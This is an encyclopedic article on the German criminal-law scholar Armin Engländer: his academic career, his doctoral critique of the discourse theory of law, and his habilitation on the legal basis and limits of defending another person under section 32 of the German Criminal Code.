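# Armin Engländer: career and writings in criminal law and legal philosophy

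## Studies and academic posts from Frankfurt to Munich

Armin Engländer (born 1969 in Frankfurt am Main) is a German legal scholar who works on criminal law and legal philosophy. Since October 2014 he has been a professor at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich (LMU), where he holds the chair listed in LMU Munich's *Chairs and Professorships* as Criminal Law and Procedure, Legal Philosophy and Sociology of Law. He has written two monographs. *Diskurs als Rechtsquelle?* (2002) ("Discourse as a Source of Law?"), his doctoral thesis, is a critique of the view that the rules of rational argument can show legal norms to be right. *Grund und Grenzen der Nothilfe* (2008) ("Basis and Limits of the Defence of Others") is about the right to defend another person against an attack. LMU Munich's profile *Prof. Dr. Armin Engländer* lists his main research interests as self-defence and necessity, twentieth-century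 legal theory, and critical rationalism, the view first developed by Karl Popper that people can test and criticise their beliefs but never finally prove them.

### Legal doctrine and legal philosophy

Legal doctrine, in German *Dogmatik*, is the systematic interpretation of the law in force. A doctrinal scholar uses the wording of a statute, its purpose and court decisions to work out a reading that fits the rest of the law and gives an answer in difficult new cases. Legal philosophers ask instead whether the law is good, what law is, and whether anyone can prove a legal norm right.

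Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows a passer-by who sees one stranger rob another to intervene. Its wording is short and does not cover every such case, which leaves doctrinal questions such as how much force the passer-by may use and whether the victim can refuse the help. These are difficult to settle without some view on the philosophical question of why a private person may use force on someone else's behalf at all in a state that has a police force.

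German law faculties often combine a field of law with philosophy in one chair. According to LMU Munich, Ulrich Haltern combines public law and European Union law with the philosophy of law there, and Peter M. Huber combines public law with the philosophy of the state. Engländer's combination of criminal law and legal philosophy is therefore not unusual. The holder of such a chair has normally completed the full training of a practising lawyer and teaches future judges and attorneys as well as future philosophers of law.

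### Justification and excuse

Much of Engländer's work draws on the criminal law distinction between justification and excuse. In 2009, Universität Passau's magazine, *Campus Passau*, introduced him as a new professor and listed self-defence, necessity and the other grounds of justification and excuse first among his specialities.

German criminal lawyers ask first whether an act fits the description of an offence, then whether it was unlawful, and then whether the person is to blame for it. A justification removes the unlawfulness, while an excuse leaves the act unlawful but removes the blame. The court acquits in either case.

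Whether an act is justified or only excused affects other people's rights. Self-defence is available only against an *unlawful* attack. If A breaks B's arm to stop B from stabbing A, A acts lawfully, so B may not hit back in self-defence. Now suppose that two shipwrecked people reach a plank that can carry only one, and the stronger pushes the weaker off. Nothing justifies the push, because necessity under section 34 of the Criminal Code requires that the saved interest clearly outweigh the harmed one, and one life does not outweigh another. Section 35 may still excuse the stronger person, who acted to stay alive. But the push remains unlawful, so the weaker person may fight back, and a third person may help them. Someone who helps with a justified act also does nothing wrong, whereas someone who knowingly helps with an excused act can go to prison unless they have an excuse too.

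Self-defence is harsher than the other justifications. The rules on necessity in the Criminal Code and the Civil Code permit harm only if it meets some test of proportion. But a person defending against an attack may in principle do whatever is needed to stop it immediately and with certainty, regardless of the relative value of the interests at stake. Engländer writes that this seems, at first sight, to be an anomaly in the law on averting dangers.

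### How a German legal scholar gets a chair

German law students finish university with the first state examination. They then spend about two years in preparatory service at courts, public prosecutors' offices, administrative authorities and law firms before taking the second state examination. Those who pass both may become judges, prosecutors or attorneys without any further qualification.

A future professor usually also completes a doctorate and then a habilitation, which requires another major thesis, normally on a different subject from the doctoral thesis, and a lecture before the faculty. If the faculty is satisfied, it grants a licence to teach, the *venia legendi*, in the specific subjects it names. The scholar then becomes a *Privatdozent*, a title that carries the right to lecture but no salary.

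A salaried chair depends on a "call" (*Ruf*), usually from a different university, because German universities are reluctant to promote their own people. *Rolle rückwärts zur Rücknahme des Rufs in einem Berufungsverfahren* (2015), an essay on whether a university may take back a call, describes an appointment procedure in several steps, which the states set out in their university laws. Many scholars decline a call, often because they have another.

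Engländer waited about fifteen months between receiving his licence to teach and getting a chair, but the wait can be longer. Hans-Georg Dederer, a public lawyer who joined the Passau faculty in the same year as Engländer, received his licence in 2003. According to Universität Passau, he then stood in for absent chairholders at Bonn, Düsseldorf, Tübingen and finally Passau before getting his own chair in January 2009.

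### Frankfurt, Mainz and a doctorate from Würzburg

Engländer studied political science at the Johann Wolfgang Goethe University in Frankfurt in 1989/90. He switched to law there in 1990 and took the first state examination in 1996. His preparatory service lasted from 1996 to 1999, longer than usual because, according to Universität Passau, he took a year's special leave for his doctoral project. He took the second state examination in 1999. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, gave him a scholarship for his thesis.

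Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, two of the main developers of the discourse theory that Engländer criticised in his thesis, had both taught philosophy at the University of Frankfurt, Habermas until 1994.

In 1999 Engländer moved to the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, to Michael Hettinger's chair of criminal law, criminal procedure and the history of criminal law. He was a research associate there until 2002 and then an assistant until 2008. He later continued Hettinger's textbook. The law faculty of the University of Würzburg accepted his doctoral thesis in the winter semester of 2001/02, with Horst Dreier as supervisor and Eric Hilgendorf as second examiner.

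Engländer, who later became a professor of criminal law, wrote his first book under Dreier, a constitutional lawyer and legal philosopher. Dreier is known partly for his work on Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wanted a science of law free of moral judgement. Hilgendorf is a criminal lawyer with a second doctorate, in philosophy, and has written an introduction to Hans Albert's thought.

Engländer also thanks Albert in the preface, as an editor of *Die Einheit der Gesellschaftswissenschaften* ("The Unity of the Social Sciences"), the series that published the book. The series covers work on the borders of economics and the social sciences, and most law theses appear elsewhere. Albert was the best-known critical rationalist in Germany. He argued that every attempt at a final proof fails because the reasons go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point.

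Norbert Hoerster, whom Engländer thanks for support and criticism, taught legal philosophy at Mainz and was among the most persistent German defenders of legal positivism. On that view, whether a norm is law depends on its enactment and social effectiveness, not on its moral rightness. Engländer cites Hoerster several times when setting out the positivist position in the introduction to the thesis. In the footnotes, he also discusses a dispute about Gustav Radbruch, who held after the Second World War that an unbearably unjust statute is not valid law. The legal philosopher Arthur Kaufmann had presented Radbruch's position as a third way between positivism and its opponents. Engländer, citing Dreier, places Radbruch firmly among the opponents.

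In the preface, Engländer most warmly thanks the sociologist Michael Baurmann for years of discussion, encouragement and criticism. Baurmann explains norms and the institutions of the constitutional state from the interests of the people who live under them, without assuming that anyone can know an objective moral truth. The last chapter of the thesis, on enlightened self-interest as a basis for law, takes a similar approach.

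Engländer also thanks Klaus Lüderssen, a Frankfurt criminal lawyer interested in legal theory. People often thank their critics in prefaces, so the acknowledgements shouldn't be read as a list of allies. Still, positivism, critical rationalism and an account of law based on interests make up a fairly definite outlook, from which discourse theory looks doubtful from the start. None of the four discourse theorists whom the thesis mainly discusses (Habermas, Apel, Robert Alexy and Klaus Günther) appears in the acknowledgements.

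### The Mainz habilitation

Engländer moved from philosophy to criminal law with his habilitation. The faculty of law and economics at Mainz completed the procedure in January 2008, based on his thesis on the defence of others and a lecture on bodily injury resulting in death.

The lecture topic is purely doctrinal. Under section 227 of the Criminal Code, a person who deliberately injures someone and thereby negligently causes that person's death faces at least three years in prison. Negligent killing alone carries a maximum of five years, and a fine is possible. To justify the higher penalty, German courts and scholars require not only that the injury caused the death but also that the death resulted from the particular danger the injury carried. This link is the *Gefahrenzusammenhang* in the title of Engländer's lecture. It is harder to establish when, for example, a man who has been hit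 a few times panics, climbs out of a window to get away and dies from the fall rather than the blows. Whether his death falls under section 227 depends on whether the relevant danger is that of the wound alone or of the whole violent episode.

Engländer's habilitation licensed him to teach criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and legal theory. The last two overlap a good deal. Roughly, legal theorists study the concept and structure of legal norms, while legal philosophers also ask what could justify them. From mid-July 2008 he was an *Akademischer Rat*, a civil-service post for university teachers below the rank of professor.

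In the preface, dated June 2008, Engländer calls Hettinger his revered teacher and thanks him for leaving him time to write, which the 2002 preface to the first book also mentions. The second examiner was Volker Erb, a Mainz criminal lawyer who has written a large commentary on section 32. Engländer describes him as a real expert on self-defence who was always ready to talk. Frank Saliger, who helped in the search for a topic, is the only person apart from Hettinger whom Engländer thanks in both books. Saliger works in both criminal law and legal philosophy, and Engländer's doctoral thesis cites his 1995 study of Radbruch's formula as a comprehensive treatment. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funding body, contributed to the cost of printing.

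### Passau and Munich

In 2008, Trier and Passau each offered Engländer a professorship. He declined the offer from Trier, as LMU Munich (2015) reported in its magazine, and in April 2009 he succeeded Bernhard Haffke in the chair at Passau. Universität Passau announced it as the chair of criminal law and criminal procedure. The later notice from LMU Munich adds economic criminal law and legal philosophy to the title.

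He stayed for five and a half years. On 1 October 2014 Engländer became professor of criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and legal theory at LMU's law faculty, at W3, the top salary grade for German professors. The magazine reported that in Munich he planned to work on the general part of criminal law (the rules that apply to all offences) and on criminal procedure, with attention to the philosophical foundations of both. He also planned research on the nature of norms and on the relation between law and morality, partly through the university's centre for ethics.

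Engländer made an early public appearance under his new affiliation in May 2015, at a criminal law conference in Augsburg. The programme, published by the German science news service idw, lists his paper as the first of two on whether the theory of legal goods still matters in a modern constitutional state, a question that is hard for a criminal lawyer to answer without philosophy. Under that theory, the state may punish only conduct that harms or endangers a definite good, such as life, property or the working of the courts.

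The Munich chair's title now includes legal sociology instead of the legal theory named in the 2015 notice. LMU Munich lists Bernd Schünemann, born in 1944, as an emeritus professor at the chair. The IxTheo library record *Schünemann, Bernd 1944-* gives his professorship the same four subjects as the chair's current title: criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and legal sociology.

LMU Munich's *Chairs and Professorships of Criminal Law* lists five chairs, including Engländer's, and one further professorship. The university says the six professors jointly head its institute for criminal law, legal philosophy and legal informatics. One of them is Saliger, who helped Engländer find a topic for his habilitation. Saliger held a chair in Tübingen until March 2016 and, according to LMU Munich, has chaired the administrative board of the Gustav Radbruch foundation since 2017.

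## The doctoral thesis of 2002 on the discourse theory of law

In *Diskurs als Rechtsquelle?*, his Würzburg doctoral thesis, Engländer examines the claim by Habermas, Apel, Alexy and Günther that people who argue with one another already accept certain rules, and that these rules are enough to show which legal norms are right. On this view, the central norms of a constitutional state are a matter of insight rather than parliamentary decision. Engländer spends most of the book criticizing this derivation. In the last twenty pages or so, he presents his own alternative, which appeals only to people's interests.

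### Natural law and legal positivism

The dispute behind the book is about what counts as law. Legal positivists count a statute as law if a parliament passed it by the proper procedure and the police and courts enforce it. Natural lawyers add a moral condition. Engländer points out that modern natural lawyers require only that enacted law not stray too far from what is morally right, and don't try to deduce all legislation from timeless principles.

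Radbruch's formula, published in 1946, is the best-known version. Radbruch gave enacted law precedence for the sake of legal certainty, even where it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes unbearable. He added a sharper test, under which the enactments of lawmakers who never aimed at justice and deliberately denied equality are not law at all.

German courts applied the formula to Nazi crimes and used it again after reunification. An East German border guard who had shot a fugitive could argue that East German law, as officials applied it, permitted the shot. If that law was void from the start, the shooting was already a crime when he fired. Positivists object that this is disguised retroactive punishment. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the only honest options were to leave the offender unpunished or to pass an openly retroactive statute and admit that it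 sacrificed a principle.

According to Engländer, natural lawyers and positivists both accept that studying how people use the word "law" cannot settle its definition. They defend their definitions by the consequences instead. Natural lawyers mostly point to legal practice, such as the border cases, and positivists to legal science, which needs to describe the rules in force whether they are good or bad.

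The rest of the book depends on two further positivist arguments. According to the irrelevance argument, moral rightness makes no difference to legal validity even if someone can prove it. A proof that slavery is wrong would not alter the fact that Roman courts upheld the rights of slave owners. The more fundamental relativism argument is that anyone who makes morality a condition of law must be able to find out what is morally right. Relativists hold that this is impossible because every moral judgement ultimately depends on somebody's attitudes and interests. Kelsen added that natural lawyers had proclaimed several contradictory natural laws.

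A positivist does not need the relativism argument. Engländer mentions John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist, who thought that moral principles had an objective basis but still kept them out of the definition of law. Engländer disagrees with the sociologist Max Weber, a relativist who considered ultimate value judgements beyond criticism, and replies that people can criticise a value judgement rationally even if no one can derive it from knowledge.

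Discourse theorists have to defeat both arguments, and Engländer calls their theory the most ambitious non-positivist theory of the day. Carsten Bäcker, editor of *Rechtsdiskurs, Rechtsprinzipien, Rechtsbegriff* (2022), a volume on Alexy's theory of fundamental rights, describes Alexy's concept of law as a moderate non-positivism along the lines of Radbruch's formula, based on a discourse-theoretic justification of human rights.

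### From conversation to law

Habermas distinguishes two ways of getting other people to do things. A man who wants his neighbour to turn the music down can threaten to call the landlord. This is strategic action, because he tries to change the neighbour's incentives. Or he can explain that his child is asleep and hope that the neighbour accepts this as a reason. Habermas calls this communicative action and considers it the basic use of language. Strategic uses depend on it, since a lie only works on listeners who expect the truth. To support this view, he draws on speech-act theory, the study of what people do in speaking, such as promising or warning.

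If the neighbour disputes the reason, the two may start to argue about who is right. The theorists call this exchange a discourse. They say that those who enter it seriously presuppose that anyone able to speak may take part, that everyone may question anything, and that only the better argument counts. Real arguments fall short of this, so Alexy describes an ideal discourse with unlimited time and participants, complete information, no coercion and no prejudice. By definition it can never take place, but it serves as a test of whether a norm could result from such a discourse.

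Two principles extend the theory to norms. Under the discourse principle (D), a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse. Zech (2012), in a study of Habermas's justification of basic rights, treats D as the criterion on which the rest depends. The universalisation principle (U) defines this agreement more closely. All those affected must be able to accept, without coercion, the consequences that general observance of the norm would foreseeably have for each person's interests. To test a ban on noise at night, one would have to ask light sleepers, bar owners and late-shift workers. The textbook chapter *Diskurs- bzw. Deliberationsethik und Deliberative Demokratietheorie* (2019) notes that Habermas himself compares his ethics with Kant's categorical imperative and John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles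 without knowing their own place in society. A person can carry out Kant's test alone, whereas Habermas wants the people concerned to talk to each other.

The theorists give different reasons why law is needed as well as morality. Habermas gives the functional reason that large modern societies cannot rely on conscience and shared tradition to hold them together. Apel and Alexy give the moral reason that it is unfair to expect people to keep rules that others break without penalty. Habermas then applies the discourse principle (D) to the form of law. He argues that people who want to regulate their common life by law must grant each other equal liberties, membership and access to courts, then rights to take part in legislation, and finally the living conditions they need to use these rights.

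Discourse theory treats legislation as a discourse about which norms deserve everyone's agreement. It also treats judging as a discourse, and Alexy's 1978 work on legal argumentation was the starting point for this view. Menéndez calls the work ground-breaking and says that Alexy describes legal reasoning as a practice of giving reasons that makes it possible to assess norms rationally. Alexy treats legal reasoning as a special case of general moral argument, with statutes and precedents as extra constraints. Günther instead separates whether a norm is valid from whether it fits the case at hand. For example, the norm that promises must be kept is valid, but a man who has promised to come to dinner and finds an injured cyclist on the way should stop and help.

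### What an arguer has to accept

Engländer begins with the presuppositions of argument, because D and U have no basis if these bind nobody. Apel relies mainly on the performative contradiction, a clash between what people say and what they must assume in order to say it. Felix Ekardt, a legal scholar who defends a revised discourse theory in *Toward a New Approach in Discourse Theory of Justice and Law* (2014), gives short examples modelled on Alexy's. In one, a speaker says that everybody was able to agree on a good reason once Mr P had been silenced. The remark defeats itself because a good reason is one that could convince P too, and by silencing him the others gave up the chance to find out whether theirs could. Ekardt infers that anyone who gives reasons in a dispute about justice must respect the other side as equals.

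The example does show that the speaker cannot offer this agreement as evidence, but it is harder to derive a duty from that. Someone who admits that he silenced P just to get home earlier does not contradict himself, however badly he has behaved. And an assumption that nobody can avoid making might still be false. Engländer took the epigraph of his introduction from the philosopher John Mackie, who warned that the claim to objectivity does not prove itself, however deeply it is rooted in language and thought.

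Engländer next examines strict reflection, the method by which Apel's pupil Wolfgang Kuhlmann tried to close the gap. Kuhlmann answers Albert's argument against final proofs by saying that no proof in the ordinary sense is necessary, because people who doubt the rules of argument can notice, while doubting, that they are already following them. But when they put into words what they have noticed, they can be mistaken, because a description of one's own activity can be wrong like any other. For this reason Ekardt, who agrees with Kuhlmann on most things, is reluctant to speak of an "ultimate justification".

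The remaining argument is the analysis of speech acts, including Habermas's thesis that language is by nature directed at agreement. Orders, threats and advertisements are also ordinary uses of language, so the thesis needs an argument that they are secondary. Engländer concludes that the discourse theorists have not convincingly justified their assumptions about language. Ekardt, who defends the theory, never mentions Engländer but also disputes that every assertion contains a claim to validity and that language aims at consensus. He bases his own argument only on words like "because" and "therefore". Engländer's doubts about the theory's linguistic foundation look well placed, since even a defender abandons it.

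Habermas also has a more modest version. He compares himself to a linguist who works out the grammar that native speakers follow without being able to state it. The presuppositions of argument are then hypotheses about what competent speakers know, and evidence could refute them. But how people ought to act does not follow from how they talk. Ekardt answers that facts about what is impossible do matter, because a norm nobody can obey is invalid, and that no normal human being can go through life without giving reasons. Even if that is true, a person can give reasons every day and still treat other people badly, which the norm would have to rule out.

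### From the rules of argument to D and U

Even if everyone who argues accepts the rules, they are rules for a conversation, whereas U tests norms about what people do afterwards. A slave owner could debate slavery with a philosopher, listen to every objection, and still keep his slaves. He would have broken a rule of debate only if the rules entitle the slaves to take part as well. Assuming that they do presupposes that the slaves count as equals, which is the point in dispute.

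Engländer treats Habermas's and Apel's derivations of U separately and gives most of the space to Habermas's. Ekardt also complains that Habermas and Alexy have not made clear how rules for discussing justice become rules for action. His own solution is that reasons about justice are meant for anyone who could refute them, so the speaker owes respect to absent people too, and that every action changes the conditions for later discussions. This works quite well against the slave owner, since slaves are hardly free to argue. But a pickpocket who takes ten euros from a rich man leaves him as able to argue as before, so it is less obvious which rule of discourse the theft violates.

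### Liberties, majorities and judges

The law allows a woman to sell the family house without telling her relatives why. She needs no good reason, let alone one that would convince them. In a discourse, by contrast, she would have to defend her decision if challenged. Habermas explains this difference by saying that individual liberties release people from the duties of communication. It remains puzzling how a theory that starts from those duties could justify a right to opt out of them.

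Engländer discusses this explanation, then an attempt to derive liberties from the principle of autonomy, and finally their function of warding off interference. He finds that discourse theory cannot adequately justify individual liberties, which would leave a central part of the modern constitutional state without support. The objection is serious because Habermas wanted to explain that state rather than replace it.

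Ekardt thinks that earlier discourse ethics may lack the core of all justice because it has no theory of freedom. He also denies that anyone has a duty to take part in discourse. He repairs the theory by broadening its idea of respect. He argues that people without a free choice of occupation or private correspondence have fewer ways to inform themselves and form their own views, and are less able to assess arguments freely. This supports the liberties that make people better at arguing. To justify the other liberties, Ekardt assumes that full respect for autonomy means giving each person as much freedom as the autonomy of everyone else allows. Most liberals would accept that assumption, but it is so close to his conclusion that the rules of argument add little support.

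D requires that everyone could agree, but parliaments decide by vote, and deputies bargain and follow the party line. Habermas regards a majority decision as a provisional result that the losers can reopen later. That is plausible for a tax rate but much less so for a dam that has already flooded a valley. Apel worries that a politician who deals openly with opponents who do not do the same puts the people he is responsible for at risk. Engländer discusses both views and contrasts the principle of consensus with majority rule.

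Ekardt avoids the clash by asking what people could accept rather than what they do accept, because requiring actual consent would give every stubborn person a veto. But he also shows that this standard is hard to apply in its classical form. If whatever a real discussion produces is valid, there is no standard left for judging the result. Requiring the result to be impartial as well brings back the original question of what impartiality requires, which someone then has to answer.

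Alexy argues that court judgments necessarily make a claim to correctness, moral as well as legal. He imagines a judge who sentences the accused to life imprisonment and adds that the sentence is wrong, and he takes the absurdity of the addition as a sign of this claim. A positivist can agree that the addition is absurd but explain it by law alone, since the judge has announced a sentence while denying that the law supports it. Statutes often allow several readings, and Engländer explains in his introduction that positivists let judges choose among them on moral grounds. They deny only that this makes morality part of the concept of law.

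A trial also does not look much like a discourse, since the accused has not chosen to come, wants an acquittal more than the truth, and may stay silent. Engländer criticises both Alexy's special-case model and Günther's model of fit. Bäcker disagrees with him on the special case. In *Begründen und Entscheiden*, Bäcker defends Alexy's thesis against its many critics but drops the ideal discourse and the search for absolute correctness. For Bäcker, a judgment can be correct only relative to the discourse in which people justified it, and the standard for that discourse is an ideal that varies with history and culture.

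This hardly answers Engländer's main criticism. Engländer denied that the rules of argument yield objectively right norms, and Bäcker no longer claims that they do. A relativist could accept most of Bäcker's theory. Engländer and Bäcker would still disagree about whether argument in court is a kind of moral discourse.

The *Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie* published a review of the book, *Armin Engländer. Diskurs als Rechtsquelle?* (2006), and Volker Neumann (2011) reviewed it for the *Zeitschrift für öffentliches Recht* nine years after it came out. The publisher, Mohr Siebeck, issued an unrevised ebook in 2025.

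### The constitutional state from self-interest

Engländer holds that norms can be rationally justified without objective morality. His alternative starts from *homo oeconomicus*, the economists' model of a person who chooses the best means to his or her own ends. He places such people in a situation without norms and asks whether they would have an interest in creating a constitutional state.

They would certainly have an interest in cooperating, but that alone does not make them cooperate. In an example that goes back to David Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. If helping with the other's harvest means a loss of 1 and receiving help means a gain of 3, each farmer gains 2 when both help and nothing when neither does. A farmer who receives help without returning it gains 3 and leaves the other with a loss of 1. Each therefore does better by not helping, whatever the other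 does, and both end up with nothing.

The farmers can escape the dilemma by looking further ahead. If they expect to remain neighbours, the one who cheats gets 3 in the first year and no help afterwards, while the one who cooperates has 4 after two years and 6 after three. *Vertragstheoretische Ethik* (2016) describes agreement on moral norms as the way out of such dilemmas, and mentions Mackie, the source of Engländer's motto, whose moral theory is built on enlightened self-interest.

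Repeated dealings don't protect people from a stranger who steals the harvest and disappears. In Engländer's account, people therefore move from joint enterprises to protective associations, and from these to the state. An association strong enough to stop thieves is also strong enough to rob its own members, which gives them a reason to want limits on its power. Engländer distinguishes the question of whether citizens have an interest in the core institutions of a constitutional state from the question of whether people who all look after themselves can achieve such a state. The second question is harder because judges and police officers are self-interested too. In his habilitation, he later used interests again to justify rights of defence.

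Agreement means something different here than it does for Habermas. Tschentscher's *Der Konsensbegriff in Vertrags- und Diskurstheorien* begins with a supermarket checkout, where customers and the shop agree on contracts all day without either having to convince the other of anything. Tschentscher describes rational choice and the discursive justification of law as so far irreconcilable, and doubts that the word "consensus" really connects them.

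One of Ekardt's several objections to theories of this type is that sceptics refute themselves, because anyone who says that no norm is objectively valid is making a normative judgement and claiming objective validity for it. This seems wrong. The sceptic's sentence is about norms, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do, and Ekardt's reply that it is still normative is more an assertion than an argument. He also asks why people's actual preferences should make anything right, given that many Germans approved of the Third Reich. This objection has limited force against Engländer, who claims that people with certain interests have reason to want the state, not that those interests make it objectively right.

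The idea of grounding morality in an agreement between self-interested people is old, with traces in Plato and a fuller version in Epicurus, and *Zur Reichweite des moralischen Kontraktualismus* argues that its supporters expect too much of it. The harder objection is about people with little to offer. If one farmer is strong enough to take the other's crop every year, he doesn't need to help with the harvest. Supporters can reply that strength does not last. The strong farmer will grow old, may fall ill, and cannot be sure that his sons will be as strong as he is, so general rights are sensible insurance for him too.

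Insurance makes sense only against things that might still happen to the insured. A healthy adult can no longer be born with a severe disability, and nobody alive today will have to live in the year 2200. Ekardt raises the case of future generations, who cannot reward or punish anyone now living. An interest-based theory can protect them to the extent that people now alive care about them, as most people care about their own children and grandchildren. Where nobody cares, the theory gives them no protection, and discourse theorists would say that a theory of rights should protect people in exactly those cases.

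## The habilitation thesis of 2008 on defending another person

In *Grund und Grenzen der Nothilfe*, Engländer applies the interest-based view of law from the end of his doctoral thesis to a single provision, section 32 of the Criminal Code. He asks why one person may injure an attacker to protect another, and how far this permission goes. The book combines doctrine with philosophy, because in working out the section's purpose Engländer also asks whether such a harsh rule is defensible at all.

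### Defence without weighing

Section 32 defines self-defence as the defence necessary to avert a present unlawful attack from oneself or another person. Lawyers take "necessary" to mean that the defence must be capable of stopping or at least weakening the attack, and that the defender must choose the least harmful of any equally effective means. Nobody weighs the attacker's interests against those being defended, so a shopkeeper who can stop a thief only by breaking his arm may in principle do so to save a bottle of whisky. He need not run away or call for help first.

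Under the milder rules on necessity, a hiker in a blizzard may break into a stranger's hut, but only because the danger to the hiker is far greater than the damage to the hut. Someone attacked by a dog may injure it unless the damage is out of proportion to the danger. Wilenmann explains in *Freiheitsdistribution und Verantwortungsbegriff* (2014) that Section 32 does not apply to the dog because an animal cannot commit an unlawful attack. Lawyers call the dog case defensive necessity because the harm falls on the source of the danger rather than on an outsider like the hut's owner. Police officers must also refrain from disproportionate measures, even if nothing else would avert the danger.

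The section gives a passer-by who is in no danger the same power as a frightened victim, with whom it is easy to sympathise even if the victim hits too hard. Engländer asks whether this rule is just a leftover from nineteenth-century liberalism.

Most textbooks say little about a passer-by who defends someone else. Claus Roxin, for example, writes that the same rules apply in principle as for people who defend themselves. Engländer thinks that a case with three people raises questions that cannot be answered by looking at a case with two. For example, if a victim may defend himself only mildly because he provoked the attack, the passer-by may or may not be bound by the same limit. The answer may depend on whether the passer-by is using the victim's power to defend or his own.

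### The legal order or the victim

Engländer separates two questions that he thinks other scholars often run together: what the defender defends, and why defending it justifies injuring the attacker.

Some scholars hold that the defender upholds the legal order and that the victim's safety is only a side effect. Eberhard Schmidhäuser was the best-known supporter of this view. Kaspar (2013) reports in *„Rechtsbewährung“ als Grundprinzip der Notwehr?* that Schmidhäuser concluded that an owner may shoot an adult fruit thief who ignores a warning to come down from the tree.

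Section 32 fits this account badly. It covers attacks on the interests of individuals, so a private person may not use force to stop a witness from lying in court, although perjury breaks the law as much as theft does. Kaspar cites Engländer for this objection and several others. It is an exaggeration to say that a theft endangers the whole legal order. If it did, a murder would endanger it more, and the permitted force should increase with the seriousness of the attack. The police also uphold the legal order, yet they must act proportionately.

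In 2008 most scholars, and the Federal Court of Justice, held that the defender protects both the legal order and the victim. Their main argument was that protecting the victim cannot by itself explain why the rule is so harsh, since the law lets a victim stay and fight even when running away would be safer, as it often is.

Engländer points out that this reasoning is often circular. Its supporters infer that the defender upholds the legal order from the fact that he has no duty to retreat, and then explain the lack of that duty by the need to uphold the legal order. He also objects that many of them name the two things the defender protects without saying why protecting them justifies the injury.

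The connection with the legal order could be deterrence, since perhaps fewer people will steal if thieves expect broken arms. Kaspar defends a weak version of this idea but gives evidence against a strong one. Research on punishment suggests that the likelihood of getting caught may deter offenders, while the severity of the penalty makes no difference. And in a study by Knut Amelung and Ines Kilian in Dresden, most people assumed that a defence must be proportionate and that killing to protect property is illegal, so the harsh rule can hardly deter many people because few know about it.

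### Rights and the power to enforce them

The remaining view is that the defender protects only the victim. In 2008 a growing minority held it. Its supporters still have to explain why the attacker's interests count for so little, and Engländer examines eight of their arguments before he gives his own. One is an appeal to self-preservation, which does not fit a passer-by whose own life is safe. Another is that the attacker can avoid all harm by stopping. Most attackers can, but a pickpocket can also avoid ten years in prison by not stealing, and that would not make the sentence fair.

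Engländer's own argument is about individual rights, which others have a duty to respect. As in the doctoral thesis, self-interest gives people a reason to grant each other such rights, because the rights make them safer. But a right provides little safety if its holder must put up with an attack when someone ignores it, so the holder also needs a power to enforce it. Kant had treated this power as part of the concept of a right. Engländer discusses that idea separately from his own argument, which links the power to the function of rights.

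The argument also explains why nobody has to weigh interests. If the thief's arm counted for more than the whisky, the shopkeeper's right would end whenever the thief had more to lose, and anyone willing to risk a broken arm could take small things. A duty to run away would have a similar effect, because the victim would have to give up a place where he has a right to be. According to Kaspar, Engländer accepts no limit on the power to defend, taken by itself, except that the defence must be necessary.

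A passer-by who defends a victim exercises the victim's power. Engländer therefore calls the defence of others "accessory", meaning that it depends on the victim's right. Much of the rest of the book is about how far this dependence goes.

### When the victim refuses help

Suppose a man twists Anna's arm to get her handbag. Carl, walking past, could pull him off but would probably dislocate the man's shoulder. Anna shouts to Carl to stay out of it. Carl pulls the man off anyway and dislocates his shoulder. Anna keeps her bag and is unhurt.

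If Carl can only exercise Anna's power, he has none to exercise once she refuses his help. Engländer took this position in 2024, in an article with Christian Rückert on a draft for a new section 32. A small group of criminal law professors had written the draft, and Elisa Hoven and Wolfgang Mitsch had presented it the year before. Mitsch (2024) reports in his reply, *Fortschritte im Notwehrrecht?*, that Engländer and Rückert hold that the helper's act is never justified if the victim has validly refused help. Carl would then be guilty of bodily injury. The robber's attack would still be unlawful, so Anna could go on defending herself.

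Mitsch objects that this rule mainly benefits the robber, who does not deserve it. He looks at why Anna refused. If she was afraid that the robber would panic and stab her, the law can deal with that risk directly by holding Carl liable if she gets hurt because of him, and perhaps for an attempt if she escapes unhurt. Mitsch sees no reason to punish him for injuring the robber's shoulder as well. But if the robber is Anna's brother and she wanted to spare him, punishing Carl for the shoulder injury protects the interest he ignored, her wish to keep her brother from harm.

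So the two sides disagree only about the frightened Anna. On a rights-based account, the robber loses the protection of the law only as far as someone needs to enforce Anna's right, not because he is a bad person, and Anna has decided against enforcing it in this way. Engländer's answer therefore follows from his premises. It still seems odd to punish Carl for hurting a robber when the person he wronged is Anna, and many people will find the result harsh.

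In the book, Engländer lists Mitsch among the scholars who hold that the defender protects only the victim. Scholars can evidently agree on the purpose of section 32 and still disagree about whether a victim can refuse help.

Much also depends on what counts as a valid refusal. Engländer discusses at length cases in which a child refuses help, or an adult refuses it because she wrongly believes that the attack is a joke. He also asks whether the limits on consent apply to refusals. Nobody can make a killing lawful by consenting to it, so it is at least arguable that a victim cannot forbid others to save his life.

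A helper can also affect what the victim may do. Suppose Anna is too weak to push the robber away and has only a knife, while Carl could stop him with a punch. Mitsch reports that Engländer and Rückert consider all the available means together, so Anna may not use the knife if Carl is sufficiently certain to step in. Mitsch agrees in principle but would let her use it until Carl has started to fight. Mitsch's view seems right, since strangers often hesitate.

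### Provocation, family and trifles

Section 32 justifies only a defence that is "called for" (*geboten*). Courts and scholars use this word to limit self-defence in several types of case. These limits make more conduct punishable, and the constitution requires a statute to define punishable conduct clearly, so Engländer first asks whether such a vague word is a sufficient basis for them. He then distinguishes limits inherent in the right, such as the ban on abusing it, from limits that other principles impose.

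Engländer discusses intentional provocation under the heading of abuse. For example, a man may insult a hot-tempered neighbour so that the neighbour swings at him and he can knock the neighbour down. In 2024 Engländer and Rückert recommended different consequences for intentional, knowing and careless provocation, and they would apply the limits to helpers as well. Mitsch rejects all of this, arguing that the neighbour was free not to swing and that any right the law takes away from the man benefits the neighbour.

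Many lawyers also expect more restraint within a marriage or family. Kaspar finds this unconvincing because a husband's duty to rescue his wife is hardly a reason for him to put up with more violence from her than from a stranger, and because attacks at home are especially likely to happen again.

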